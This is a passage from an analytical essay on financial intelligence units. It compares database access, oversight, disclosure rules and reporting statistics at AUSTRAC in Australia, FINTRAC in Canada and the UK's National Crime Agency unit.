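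Investigators have a serious argument for collecting every transfer report. Someone hiding income offshore may move it in payments that look ordinary to each bank, so an FIU that received only SARs would have no reports to connect. ANAO recorded that the tax office attributed 252 million dollars in additional tax assessments in 2011–12 to AUSTRAC's intelligence, though that figure covers all of the intelligence, not just the transfer reports.

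Collecting every transfer changes what a buffer has to do. When a country collects only SARs, banks make a first selection by reporting the customers they suspect. Australian law has no such step for transfers, so the customer's privacy depends entirely on the rules about who may search the records.

### From 3,266 users to 4,801

According to the audit, 3,266 people at AUSTRAC's partner agencies could search the reports online in June 2012. The agencies included police forces, security services, the tax office and Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits. Officials' level of access depended on their work, and only designated agencies could read the SARs.

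Outside officials now use the Analyst Workbench, a set of search and analysis tools that AUSTRAC runs for its own staff and its partners.

| | 2011–12 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner agencies | 39 | 42 |
| Outside users | 3,266 | 4,801 |
| Searches by outside users | 1,996,116 | 10,299,403 |
| Reports received | over 59 million | about 235 million |
| Intelligence products by AUSTRAC's analysts | 847 | 507 |

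Searches have grown much faster than users, but some of the growth may come from AUSTRAC now recording a search each time a user filters a set of results. The number of users has not risen every year. In a brief that appears to describe 2023–24, AUSTRAC (2025) counted 5,331 users in 41 agencies.

The Australian Federal Police, the tax office and the Department of Home Affairs, which handles immigration, ran the most searches in 2024–25. The 2006 act allows such broad use by making AUSTRAC responsible for giving access to its information to combat money laundering, terrorist financing "and other serious crimes".

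According to AUSTRAC, its chief executive may authorise specified officials of a federal, state or territory agency to use the Workbench. A memorandum of understanding with each agency sets the legal, security and handling requirements. Once AUSTRAC has authorised an official, it does not decide whether they should see a particular report.

The memoranda the auditors examined in 2013 also covered onward disclosure, in which an agency passes the information to another agency. The first agency had to log what it passed on. AUSTRAC had the right to inspect that log and request an audit of the agency's online searches.

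### Logs that AUSTRAC had not checked

By the time of the audit, AUSTRAC had used neither right. It relied on a letter from each partner agency confirming that it was following the rules. Yet partner agencies had already caught some of their own employees misusing AUSTRAC's data. The auditors also looked at ten agreements with foreign FIUs and found that none specifically required the other side to report a breach.

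ANAO recommended that AUSTRAC periodically review what its partners looked up and passed on. AUSTRAC agreed and said it would renegotiate the memoranda, inspect selected agencies' disclosure records and build stronger audit functions into its new system. It had also added a "reason for access" function, partly to make searches easier to audit, and a clause on breaches to its template for foreign agreements.

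AUSTRAC's annual performance figures do not show how well these checks work. The agency judges itself by 13 measures, from whether compliance reports are on time to what partners think of its intelligence, and none counts audited searches or cases of misuse.

Graded access gives customers some protection. Agencies without access to SARs cannot mistake a bank's suspicion for proof, and fewer people can pry into the most sensitive reports. But the grades depend on the official's job, not on anything the customer has done. A tax officer whose grade covers transfer reports can read the payments the importer sends his daughter as easily as those a tax evader sends to a shell company.

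A log of searches can deter an official from looking up a neighbour and help to prove it if he does. It is less useful against an official with a weak but permitted reason, because his search looks proper. The neighbour would not normally learn of the search, so he could not complain. Someone else has to read the log, preferably someone outside the agency that made the searches.

The number of searches would not make spot checks impractical. If AUSTRAC checked one search in a thousand, it would examine about 10,300 a year. At five minutes each, that would take about 860 hours, or roughly half an employee's working year. Approving every search in advance would take about 100 full-time staff, even at one minute per search, though fewer if they did not have to approve each filter separately.

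Grading and logging can limit snooping at a modest cost if someone reads the logs, but they are no substitute for a closed database. AUSTRAC's headline figures do not give the number of users who can read SARs, so we can say only that the exposure share is close to 100 per cent for the best-placed agencies and lower for the others.

### SARs waiting for an analyst

AUSTRAC's own analysts also assess reports and send some on. At the time of the audit, an automated system compared incoming reports with profiles of suspicious activity and flagged matches. Analysts assessed the flagged reports and, separately, SARs that met the unit's rules for key risks.

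AUSTRAC fell behind in assessing both detections and SARs. The queue of unassessed detections grew from 130 in February 2011 to 16,461 that August, and there were 9,214 unassessed SARs in 2011–12. AUSTRAC aimed to process 90 per cent of SARs within five working days but averaged 57.7 per cent between June 2011 and January 2013. Managers received that figure with no explanation for the missed target. ANAO was satisfied with AUSTRAC's quality checks and its procedures for sending reports out. It found that the unit gave priority to the more important reports but could not assess all those that met its own rules.

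AUSTRAC told the auditors that letting designated agencies read the SARs themselves reduced the risk of missing something important. A detective might find a SAR that AUSTRAC had not assessed, if he already had a name to search for. Direct access partly protected the police from AUSTRAC's backlog, but it may also have made clearing that backlog less urgent.

According to the audit, from 2008–09 on AUSTRAC received an average of 43,191 SARs a year and disseminated 54,113. The second number is larger presumably because it counts a report again for each agency that received it. The figures suggest that AUSTRAC forwarded many of its SARs with little filtering, but the proportion can't be calculated from them.

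Since then the number of SARs has risen to more than ten times that average, while the annual number of intelligence products has fallen. AUSTRAC may count products differently now, and one product can draw on many reports. Even so, 507 products amount to about one for every 900 SARs. AUSTRAC accepted the auditors' recommendation that it monitor backlogs and processing times. It may do so internally, but neither is among its 13 performance measures.

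### What the success rates measure

The annual report gives several high percentages for the value of AUSTRAC's work. They measure quite different things.

| Result | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Referrals to four selected taskforces that produced an "outcome" | 115 of 177 referrals |
| 50% | Products on a new theme, threat or insight for which a partner confirmed an outcome | 115 of 228 products |
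| 80% | Survey respondents who said AUSTRAC's intelligence had at least "somewhat of an impact" on their work | 187 people at 30 partner organisations, weighted by partner |
| 98% | Workbench users who said the same of its data | 64 replies from 4,801 users |

An "outcome" can be any positive step the recipient takes to advance its work, such as opening a new line of inquiry, and need not be an arrest or a charge. The 65 per cent depends heavily on one recipient, the Money Laundering Taskforce, which reported outcomes from 86 of its 106 referrals. The other three taskforces, which deal with foreign interference, terrorist financing and serious financial crime, reported outcomes from 29 of 71, or 41 per cent.

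The 50 per cent result was up from 36 per cent a year earlier. AUSTRAC attributes the rise to better training and more complete reporting, and says it also tried to obtain more feedback. A product counts as a success only if a partner replies, so more replies alone can raise the percentage. Feedback has long been scarce. In 2011–12 partners returned 242 feedback forms for 1,513 disseminations, or 16 per cent, and some told the auditors they saw little value in the forms. In 2024–25 AUSTRAC received specific feedback on 151 of its 507 products, or 30 per cent.

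The survey of Workbench users is too small to support firm conclusions. AUSTRAC gives the number of replies as 64 in one sentence and 68 in another, and both are less than 1.5 per cent of users. Those who replied may well have been the users who found the data useful.

AUSTRAC used to publish a more objective measure, the tax revenue and liabilities that the tax office attributed to AUSTRAC's data and intelligence. It dropped this measure and five others from its corporate plan for 2024–28, saying that the six were no longer relevant or did not contribute meaningfully to assessing its performance. Tax revenue was a narrow measure that did not cover counter-terrorism work, but it recorded a result rather than an opinion. Police results are harder to count. Police agencies told the auditors that an investigation can take years and draw on many sources, so they could not readily say whether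 a particular AUSTRAC report had led to a prosecution.

### Bankers and police in the same room

An administrative FIU is supposed to keep banks at a distance from the police, but AUSTRAC also brings them together. In 2017 it founded the Fintel Alliance, a partnership with large banks, money-transfer companies, gambling operators, police forces and other government agencies. Their staff work together in AUSTRAC's Sydney and Melbourne offices, according to Mondaq's *Challenges, Considerations And Barriers To Effective Public-to-private Information Sharing*. The article credits the alliance with identifying people and companies behind fraudulent mortgages that may total hundreds of millions of dollars.

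Alliance members can learn from police what to look for, and they put a code on SARs that relate to the alliance's priorities. AUSTRAC received 18,791 coded reports in 2024–25, about four per cent of all SARs and 48 per cent more than the year before. But AUSTRAC notes that many carried codes from earlier years, so the increase may not reflect the alliance's current work.

The alliance has also begun to analyse customer data that banks did not report as suspicious. In the first project of its Collaborative Analytics Hub, AUSTRAC used legal notices to obtain participating banks' records of cash deposits at branches and machines. Data specialists from AUSTRAC and the banks chose the fields they needed and built tools to search the combined records. AUSTRAC says the project quickly identified previously hidden criminal networks, and that police are now acting against them.

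If the tile importer had spread his eleven deposits among four banks, each might have seen too few to worry about, but the hub could have put them together. To do so, it would also have examined the deposits of market traders and restaurant owners. The records presumably included deposits under 10,000 dollars, since banks already report larger ones.

AUSTRAC expanded the alliance in April 2025, and its strategy aims for near real-time access to combined financial data and intelligence on a single platform. Mondaq points out that smaller firms outside the alliance, which may face higher money laundering risks, may not receive the information they need to recognise laundering.

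### Lawyers, accountants and estate agents

Since 1 July 2026 the reporting duties have also covered lawyers, conveyancers, accountants, estate agents, company-service providers, and dealers in precious metals and stones, according to Mondaq's *AML/CTF Reforms Are Now Live*. Finance Magnates' *AUSTRAC Names AI and Crypto as New Laundering Layers* puts the number of new firms at 80,000, about four times the number AUSTRAC regulated in 2024–25.

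The number of reports is unlikely to grow in proportion to the number of firms. If each new firm filed one SAR a year, SARs would increase by about 18 per cent from their 2024–25 level and total reports by about 0.03 per cent. Many may file none. In MLex's *Australia flags low suspicious transaction reporting in wealth sector* (2026), AUSTRAC says 98 per cent of wealth-management businesses filed no SAR in 2025, while three businesses filed more than two-thirds of the sector's total. AUSTRAC (2025) described a similar pattern in other sectors in its regulatory priorities for 2025–26.

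The change will affect small firms more than it affects the database. AUSTRAC's *Cost to small business* (2026) cites a government estimate that a business with a turnover below 200,000 dollars would spend 4,460 dollars to set up and 6,020 dollars a year after that. AUSTRAC expects its ready-made compliance kits to cut the initial cost to about 1,300 dollars. The new firms must also comply with privacy law. Australia's privacy regulator has told reporting entities to collect only what is reasonably necessary and not to keep copies of identity documents.

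AUSTRAC is urging firms that never report to start, but it also wants fewer SARs that add little to intelligence. In the same set of briefs, prepared for a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, its chief executive says he has offered the government changes that would reduce their number and concentrate SARs on high-risk matters. The changes would affect only SARs, the smallest of the three main categories of report. Bright Law's *AML/CTF update June 2026* (2026) notes that the existing duty to report international transfers continues until a new framework replaces it.

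## FINTRAC in Canada, where police cannot search the database

A Canadian detective cannot look up whether a bank has reported the tile importer. The Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC), the country's FIU, keeps its reports in a closed database, and the police see only what FINTRAC sends them. FINTRAC, like the Dutch FIU, is what the IMF and World Bank call a "closed-box" unit, and it is a far better test of the buffer idea than FinCEN or AUSTRAC.

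Like AUSTRAC, FINTRAC is a regulator as well as an intelligence unit. It supervises more than 35,000 businesses, and its plan for 2026–27 provides for 581 full-time staff to do both jobs. It answers to the finance minister. FINTRAC describes itself as independent from the police and the other bodies that receive its intelligence in its *Quarterly financial report for the quarter ended June 30, 2026*.

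### A ban with exceptions

Under the 2025 version of the Act that governs FINTRAC, the agency "shall not disclose" what a business has reported to it unless a listed exception applies. The ban covers threshold reports as well as SARs, which Canada calls suspicious transaction reports. FinCEN can open its database to a new agency by signing a memorandum, but FINTRAC would need a provision in the statute to do the same.

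The main exception is in section 55(3) of the Government of Canada's *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Act* (2000). As the text stood before Parliament amended the Act in March 2026, the exception worked in four steps.

1. FINTRAC analyses the reports and the other information it holds.
2. It decides whether it has reasonable grounds to suspect that some of this information would be relevant to investigating or prosecuting money laundering, terrorist financing or the evasion of sanctions.
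3. If it has such grounds, it "shall disclose" the information to the appropriate police force. Some other bodies, such as the tax agency, receive it only on a further condition.
4. It may send only "designated information", a category that the Act defines. Broadly, this means who moved the money, through which accounts, when and how much.

The test requires little certainty. FINTRAC only has to suspect, as the bank did, and the information only has to be relevant to a case. But someone at FINTRAC must connect the report to one of the listed offences before the police can read it. If customs records show that the importer brings in a container of tiles every month, FINTRAC has no grounds for suspicion and the ban still applies.

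The word "shall" also limits FINTRAC. Once the test is met, the agency cannot withhold the information, even if the case looks minor or a bank would prefer discretion. Under Egmont's charter, an FIU should choose who receives its intelligence, but in Canada Parliament has drawn up the list of recipients, and FINTRAC decides only whether the facts meet the test.

Restricting disclosure to money laundering, terrorism and sanctions still leaves room for disclosures about almost any profitable crime, because nearly all such crimes produce money to launder. According to FINTRAC's *2024–25 Annual Report*, fraud was the underlying crime in 25 per cent of its disclosures, drugs in 20 per cent, crimes against persons (many of them human trafficking) in 16 per cent and tax evasion in 12 per cent. The restriction does little to keep information from a fraud squad, though it probably keeps it from a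 tax inspector with a routine query, who in the United States could use a SAR in an ordinary tax case.

Police can also prompt a disclosure by sending FINTRAC a "voluntary information record" that sets out their allegations about suspects. FINTRAC then searches its database and applies the same legal test. The record can supply grounds that the database lacks. For example, eleven cash deposits at a tile firm may mean little to an analyst until a drug squad writes that the firm's owner is under investigation for importing cocaine.

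Police need a judge's order to get more information from FINTRAC than it has sent them, and they also need one to get the bank's own records. FINTRAC's disclosure can help them get the order for bank records, because police use these disclosures in the sworn statements that support applications for search warrants and production orders.

### The constitutional reason

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects everyone against unreasonable search or seizure. In *Hunter v. Southam* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a search is presumed unreasonable unless someone independent has authorised it in advance. In a criminal investigation, that person normally needs reasonable grounds to believe that an offence has been committed.

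The reports that the law requires banks to file fall well short of that standard. If they went straight to the police, officers would receive some information that they would otherwise need a judge's warrant to obtain. FINTRAC, which is independent of the police, partly takes the judge's place by applying a legal test before the police see anything.

It is an imperfect substitute for a court, because FINTRAC is a government agency and needs only to suspect. Nobody argues the importer's side, and he never learns that FINTRAC considered his case.

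Canadian courts have not adopted the broad American rule from *United States v. Miller*, under which customers give up their constitutional claim to privacy by dealing with a bank. The Charter does not mention FIUs, so Parliament chose the details of the arrangement and could probably loosen some of them. But a government that gave detectives direct access to the database would have to defend the change under section 8 of the Charter.

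### Two disclosures in three start with the police

FINTRAC uses the word "disclosure" for what other units call dissemination. In 2024–25 it made 2,730 disclosures, the most in its history, and recorded what prompted each one.

| What started the disclosure | Disclosures | Share | Reports used | Reports per disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information from law enforcement | 1,771 | 65% | 424,431 | 240 |
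| FINTRAC's own initiative | 622 | 23% | 11,956 | 19 |
| Query from a foreign FIU | 169 | 6% | 70,595 | 418 |
| Information from a foreign FIU | 168 | 6% | 4,498 | 27 |
| **Total** | **2,730** | **100%** | **511,480** | **187** |

Most of FINTRAC's disclosures concern people the police had already asked about. These are also the large disclosures, because an analyst who starts with a name can gather everything the database holds on that person and his associates, which may run to hundreds of reports. Without a name, the analyst first has to notice a single odd report.

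The 622 disclosures that FINTRAC initiated covered 1,036 people and businesses, which FINTRAC notes the recipients may not have known about before. Those disclosures used about 12,000 reports from a database that receives more than 30 million a year.

FINTRAC seems to find unknown suspects most readily when banks and police have told it in advance what to look for. It takes part in seven partnerships, each focused on one kind of crime and several led by a bank. For Project Protect, which deals with human trafficking, FINTRAC published lists of warning signs in 2016 and 2021, such as payment patterns common in trafficking, so that banks would recognise and report them. In 2024–25 the project led to 316 disclosures, of which FINTRAC initiated 223. A project on romance fraud and on callers who pose as a grandchild in trouble led to another 58 that FINTRAC initiated. Together, the partnerships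 produced more than half of the 622 disclosures that FINTRAC initiated.

The closed database also appears to make police ask much less often. FINTRAC received 2,268 voluntary information records in 2024–25, including some from members of the public. The United States has about eight times as many people, so the equivalent there would be roughly 18,000 records. American agencies ran 64 million searches in fiscal 2025. A record can describe a whole network, while a search may cover one spelling of one name, but even if each record counted as a thousand searches, American agencies would still be looking people up more than three times as often. Some of the inquiries that Canadian police never make would have solved crimes and others would only have exposed people who had done nothing, but the figures don't show how many of each there are.

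### The Cullen Commission and the missing reports

In June 2022 a public inquiry in British Columbia under Austin Cullen, a former judge of the province's Supreme Court, published an 1,800-page report on money laundering. It estimated that billions of dollars in illicit money flowed through the province each year, and concluded that neither the provincial nor the federal system was effective against it. Cullen was especially critical of FINTRAC. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2022), he complained that it produced useful intelligence for the police at a low rate and encouraged banks to report defensively.

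According to OCCRP's *Canada Ill-Equipped In Fight Against Money Laundering*, FINTRAC received more than 31 million reports in 2019–20 and disclosed 2,057 intelligence packages to law enforcement, including 355 to authorities in British Columbia. That ratio of one disclosure for every 15,000 reports makes it look as if FINTRAC was keeping almost everything from the police.

The ratio compares individual reports with disclosures, which contained an average of 187 reports each in 2024–25, as the table shows. If FINTRAC received 31 million reports that year too, it made one disclosure for every 11,000 reports but sent on about 1.6 per cent of the reports, or one in 60. This dissemination share is rough because disclosures can draw on reports from earlier years, and the same report may appear in more than one disclosure.

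Most of the 31 million reports were also filed because a transaction met a threshold, not because anyone suspected a crime. Insight Threat Intelligence, a newsletter on illicit finance, points out that threshold reports make up 98 to 99 per cent of what FINTRAC receives. A Canadian bank must report large cash transactions and international transfers of 10,000 dollars or more, however ordinary they seem. A buffer that sent a large share of such reports to the police would be failing at its job. These percentages imply that perhaps 300,000 to 600,000 reports a year are filed out of suspicion.

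The newsletter attributes the inquiry's error to poor expert testimony. One witness had said that defensive reporting explained the gap between reports and disclosures, but it cannot explain reports that the law requires regardless of what the bank thinks. The figures also don't suggest that British Columbia was neglected, since the province has about 13 per cent of Canada's people and received 17 per cent of the disclosures. In a later year, according to the newsletter, FINTRAC's disclosures to the province covered 674 people and businesses and drew on more than 15,000 reports.

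Cullen may still have been right about defensive reporting where SARs are concerned. Insight Threat Intelligence concedes the possibility and says that the inquiry never explored it. More recently, Blakes' *OSFI To Assume Anti-Money Laundering Supervision Of Federal Financial Institutions* (2026), an article by a law firm that advises businesses on financial regulation, says that FINTRAC has taken an expansive view of when a bank must file a SAR and has actively enforced it, contributing to a significant rise in SARs. FINTRAC's inspectors often check samples of a bank's decisions case by case, so a compliance officer who expects that check has a strong reason to file.

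Some of the failure lay with the police. The Link's *Federal anti–money laundering regime is not effective* reports that Cullen blamed the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, for neglecting money laundering and so letting it grow unchecked since at least 2012. He attributed the neglect to cuts in the RCMP's proceeds-of-crime unit. The RCMP receives more of FINTRAC's disclosures than any other body, so better selection by FINTRAC would have changed little if no squad had time to read them.

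FINTRAC judges its usefulness by the forms that recipients of its intelligence send back. In 2024–25 it received 146 forms, covering at most 2.3 per cent of the 6,236 packages it sent out (a disclosure sent to several agencies counts as several packages). Recipients called the intelligence "actionable" in 96 per cent of the forms, which FINTRAC describes as "a clear and significant measure" of its effectiveness. However, "actionable" includes intelligence that only corroborates what investigators already knew. FINTRAC also contributed to 206 large investigations that year, which is stronger but still partial evidence of its usefulness.

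### Four months on average

The most damaging evidence against FINTRAC is that it is slow. In October 2026 Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, reported that the agency takes about four months on average to pass intelligence to law enforcement, partly because of its computer systems. Recipients surveyed by her office said the information arrived too late to be useful half the time (Duggan, *Financial intelligence watchdog plagued by delays, auditor general finds*, Canadian Press, 2026). According to the audit, such problems can hamper police in freezing assets, intercepting transactions and making arrests.

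FINTRAC responded by pointing to a more favorable review. In its evaluation of Canada, published a month earlier, FATF had praised FINTRAC for valuable intelligence that police use in most of their money-laundering investigations.

The two assessments are compatible, because police can make wide use of a system's intelligence even when it arrives too late to recover money. An inquiry into a fraud ring may last two years, and a disclosure that arrives in the fifth month can still show investigators an account they had missed. Since most disclosures respond to police requests, many go to cases that are already open and can wait. But a disclosure in the fifth month would come too late to stop the importer's wire, which reached the trading company months earlier.

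It is less clear how much of the delay comes from the closed database. An FIU that decides case by case will be slower than direct access, but applying a legal test does not take four months. FINTRAC has shown that it can set priorities. In 2024–25 it moved staff into a team that quickly produces intelligence on fentanyl and other illicit opioids, and it made more than 100 disclosures on the subject between November 2024 and March 2025. Blakes notes that the Auditor General's and FATF's concerns about timeliness apply especially to cases that are not urgent, though money leaves an account just as fast in those cases.

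FATF saw the main weakness in what happens after police receive intelligence. It rated Canada "substantial", the second of four grades, on six of its 11 measures of effectiveness and "moderate" on the other five, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s AML Report Card* (2026) lists financial intelligence among the stronger areas, and money-laundering investigations, prosecutions and asset recovery among the weaker ones. If the evaluators are right, Canada's police already receive more good intelligence than they turn into convictions, and direct access to FINTRAC's database would mainly give them more material to review.

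### What secrecy does for the people in the database

The exposure share for Canadian police is zero because they cannot search the database. This also lowers the risk that a bored or corrupt official will misuse the reports, since fewer people have access to them. FINTRAC has about 580 staff, including those who inspect businesses and run the computers, whereas FinCEN's reports had tens of thousands of outside users in 2019.

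A ban on disclosure does not limit what FINTRAC receives, however. The federal Privacy Commissioner found in audits published in 2009 and 2013 that FINTRAC held personal information it should not have received. Banks had sent reports that did not meet the legal conditions for filing, and FINTRAC had kept them.

The Commissioner's main remedy is to limit how long FINTRAC keeps its data. In evidence to a House of Commons committee reviewing the law, the Commissioner called for rigorous legal standards for collecting and sharing personal information, effective oversight, and prudent rules for keeping and destroying it, partly to protect law-abiding Canadians.

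By law, the Privacy Commissioner reviews FINTRAC's handling of personal information every two years. The latest review found improvements as well as continuing problems, according to Lexpert's *Privacy Commissioner evaluates data privacy practices at Canada's financial reporting agency*. FINTRAC accepted all nine of the changes that the review called for. Few other outsiders can check the agency on behalf of people who do not know that it holds reports about them.

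A cyberattack in March 2024 showed another limit of secrecy. The news site The Logic reported that it disabled the system small businesses use to report suspicious transactions for months. FINTRAC said at the time that the attack had not touched its intelligence or classified systems, and there is no public evidence that anyone stole reports. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada did not assess how FINTRAC recovered, but it asked for regular internal and external security assessments, including penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. It also warned that FINTRAC's move to cloud services and its use of automation and AI bring new risks.

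Keeping every report in one place makes access easier to control, but it also gives attackers a single target. The attack doesn't support the American arrangement, because copies at other agencies would add more targets. It does suggest that a closed database protects people more reliably from the police than from hackers.

### More recipients, heavier fines and a new agency

Parliament has kept the basic ban while adding exceptions. In 2024–25 FINTRAC sent packages to 16 kinds of recipient, ranging from the RCMP, which received 2,316, to the Competition Bureau, which received one. Recent changes in the law had added the foreign ministry, the fisheries and environment departments, and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises the soundness of banks. Since 26 March 2026 FINTRAC has also been able to disclose intelligence to the Commissioner of Canada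 Elections, according to Mondaq's *FINTRAC Provides Information On Recent Changes To Canada’s AML Regime*.

None of these bodies can search the database, and the newly added ones receive few packages (13 for the foreign ministry and 12 for fisheries). But each addition moves the use of the reports a little further from the reason the law made banks file them. Slovenia also widened its list of crimes gradually, and both countries weakened their limits without abolishing them.

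The amendments of March 2026 also raised the maximum penalty for a "very serious" violation from $500,000 to $20 million. A business's compliance programme must now be "reasonably designed, risk-based and effective". *Canada's Anti-money Laundering Landscape* (2026), an article by another law firm, Torys, suggests that FINTRAC might treat any violation as proof that the programme fell short of this standard. If banks expect that, they will file more marginal SARs, and analysts who already take four months will have more to read.

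Bill C-43, dated 26 November 2026, would transfer the supervision of federally regulated institutions from FINTRAC to OSFI, which would then conduct the inspections and impose the fines. The Auditor General had concluded that FINTRAC "did not effectively carry out its role in overseeing compliance". FINTRAC would remain the FIU and continue to receive banks' reports, but it would no longer punish those banks for failing to report. That could bring it closer, at least for large banks, to the neutral office that the IMF and World Bank had in mind.

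The change may not reduce defensive reporting. Blakes thinks OSFI might look more at a bank's overall programme than at individual decisions to file, but OSFI could also adopt FINTRAC's broad reading of suspicion. FINTRAC would still supervise money-transfer businesses, provincially regulated credit unions and many of the banks' own affiliates, so one banking group might have to satisfy both regulators.

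The government has also tabled legislation to create a financial crimes agency, according to CityNews' *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases* (2026). FATF wants Canada to investigate and prosecute more complex cases, and has given it three years to deal with the most important shortcomings. A specialised agency could help with that under the present disclosure rules, but it would need investigators with time to use FINTRAC's disclosures, and would need to receive them sooner than four months after the fact.

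## The United Kingdom's unit inside the National Crime Agency

Britain's FIU has long been part of a law enforcement agency. It belonged to the National Criminal Intelligence Service in 2004, when the IMF and World Bank's handbook used it as an example of a police-based unit. It moved to the Serious Organised Crime Agency in 2006 and to that agency's successor, the National Crime Agency (NCA), in 2013. The NCA investigates organised crime, so the UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU) works alongside detectives. According to the NCA, the unit has "sole national responsibility" for receiving, analysing and disseminating SARs.

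The unit received about 100,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2003. In 2024–25 it received 866,616, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. American businesses file about as many SARs per head of population. Britain does not require threshold reports, so the unit's database holds only reports that someone filed out of suspicion.

Police forces and other agencies can search most of these reports themselves. But when a business asks permission to go ahead with a suspicious transaction, the unit must decide that case within a few days.

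### Police analysts work on the open database

As in the United States, access to the British database depends mainly on which organisation an official works for. Both police and government departments have access. The unit is moving users to a new search system, the SARs Digital Service. In May 2026 the National Crime Agency's *SARs in Action* (2026), a magazine for people who file and use SARs, reported that the unit had opened the service to every organisation that already had permission to use SARs. More than 1,600 law-enforcement officials were using it, and most of the remaining users were due to join that spring.

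The new service changes how officials search the reports more than who may search them. The old systems are still running, and most users will work with both old and new for some time, so the figure of 1,600 users is a minimum for the number of people with access.

In Britain, much of the testing of suspicions happens inside the police, whereas in the handbook's model the FIU tests a suspicion before the police hear of it. A specialist group, the SARs Intelligence Development Team, has staff in each of the regional organised crime units of England and Wales. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, set it up in 2020 as part of a programme to reform the reporting system. Its members look for reports that could start or help an investigation. They have used SARs to find sex offenders, cannabis farms and fraud gangs, and have helped the tax authority issue bills worth more than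 £500,000.

The NCA says the team has caused or been instrumental in almost 150 arrests, which have led to 40 convictions. "Instrumental" can mean anything from finding the suspect to supplying a missing account number. The team has recovered £5.8 million, and investigators are holding another £14.5 million. These results are modest for a team with access to a database that gains more than 860,000 reports a year, though many of the cases are still in the courts and other users of the database produce results too.

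Spreading the analysts around the country lets them use local knowledge. An analyst in Leeds may recognise the tile importer's business partner from a local drugs inquiry that a colleague in London doesn't know about. But she works beside detectives and shares their priorities. She can decide which reports deserve an investigation but cannot stop the police from seeing the others, because they can already search them.

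### Asking before the money moves

Reporting a customer does not fully protect a British bank. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects money is criminal may itself commit a money-laundering offence by moving it, if the suspicion proves right. Suppose the tile importer's bank in Leeds becomes suspicious before it sends his 96,000 euros abroad. The bank can ask the NCA for a defence against that offence. The official name for such a request is a "defence against money laundering" SAR, but lawyers still call the system the consent regime. It works as follows:

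1. The bank files a SAR asking for a defence, and holds the payment.
2. The UKFIU has seven working days to agree or refuse. It may send the request to a police force or another agency, which can say whether it wants to act against the money.
3. If the unit agrees, or does not answer in time, the bank may make the payment with a defence.
4. If the unit refuses, the bank must hold the payment for up to 31 more days while investigators decide whether to ask a court to freeze the money. A court can extend this period by up to 186 days.
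5. If the period ends without a court order, the bank may pay.

Because silence counts as consent, the unit cannot let these requests pile up as AUSTRAC once did with its unassessed SARs. The deadline protects the customer from waiting indefinitely, but if the unit's analysis is weak or late, the money goes through. Even explicit consent does not mean the money is clean, since the police may have had no reason, or no time, to stop it.

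The unit received 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25, about 230 every working day. They made up just under seven per cent of all SARs, but the proportion varied widely between businesses. The figures below cover the NCA's new reporting portal, which received 98 per cent of the year's SARs.

| Type of business | SARs | Consent requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with a full licence | 508,817 | 26,118 | 5% |
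| Electronic money and payment firms | 141,457 | 9,723 | 7% |
| Solicitors | 2,189 | 1,286 | 59% |
| Estate and letting agents | 890 | 454 | 51% |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | 14,153 | 107 | 1% |

The procedure is useful only when a business becomes suspicious while it still controls the money. A solicitor who becomes suspicious about the deposit on a house usually does so before the sale completes, so she needs an answer more than she needs to pass on information. A cryptocurrency exchange may become suspicious only after the coins have gone.

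The unit took an average of 2.8 days to decide a case, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, a trade-press report on the unit's figures for 2024–25. This can't fairly be compared with FINTRAC's four months, because the UKFIU only has to answer a narrow question about one transaction. But it shows that an FIU can examine individual cases quickly when the law gives it a deadline and a limited decision to make.

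Most of the payments seem to go ahead. In 2024–25 the authorities obtained 2,048 account freezing orders, forfeitures and restraints, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter from a professional body for insolvency practitioners. That is one for every 28 requests. The ratio is only a rough guide to refusals, because a single refusal can lead to a freezing order and later a forfeiture, or to no order at all. Still, about 55,000 requests probably ended without the authorities taking any money. Investigators also obtained 151 extensions of the waiting period.

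The orders denied suspects £382.6 million, a record and 59 per cent more than the year before, although the number of requests rose by only one per cent. IPA takes this as a sign that the quality of SARs matters more than their quantity. It may be right, but a few large cases can greatly change the total, and the amount had fallen in the previous year. The Paypers also credits greater enforcement capacity, which could raise the total even if the reports had not improved.

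The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* provides better evidence that the procedure finds new suspects. In 2023–24, refusals in cases with no earlier police investigation rose by 61 per cent. In each of these cases, a business had drawn attention to money that the police were not already pursuing, though the percentage does not show how many cases there were. *NCA annual report highlights* (2025), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, also records a rise in refusals overall and wider use of extensions.

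In one of the NCA's own examples, a bank's monitoring system flagged a customer's payments, and the bank came to suspect that the customer was doing sex work without the right to work in Britain. The customer's passport showed that their permission to stay had expired. The bank decided to close the account and asked for a defence before returning the balance of more than £10,000. The UKFIU sent the request to a law-enforcement agency, which obtained a freezing order. The authorities eventually took more than £20,000 from several accounts.

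Before the request arrived, the agency did not know of the customer or that the customer was in Britain unlawfully. The NCA regards this as a success, and the timing was good, since the bank was about to pay the money out. The case also shows that a report can be used for purposes far from the one most people would associate with money-laundering law, because British law covers the proceeds of any crime.

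The government has tried to remove small payments from the procedure. Since 2023 banks have been able to make certain payments of less than £1,000 without asking for a defence, and The Paypers reports that the threshold rose to £3,000 in July 2025. A higher threshold spares customers delays over small sums and gives analysts more time for the rest. A bank may still have to file an ordinary SAR about a payment it no longer has to delay, because the duty to report suspicion is separate.

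### What the Law Commission found in 636 reports

The quality of the reports matters more when the police can search them. The best evidence on their quality comes from the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. In 2017 the Home Office asked it to review the consent regime, and it published its findings in *Anti-money laundering: the SARs regime* (2019).

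The NCA received 463,938 SARs in the year to March 2018, 22,691 of which included a request for consent. The Commission's reviewers examined a sample of 536 consent requests and 100 ordinary SARs, according to *Suspicious Activity Reports*, an article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. They checked whether what the reporter had written contained at least one objective ground for suspicion.

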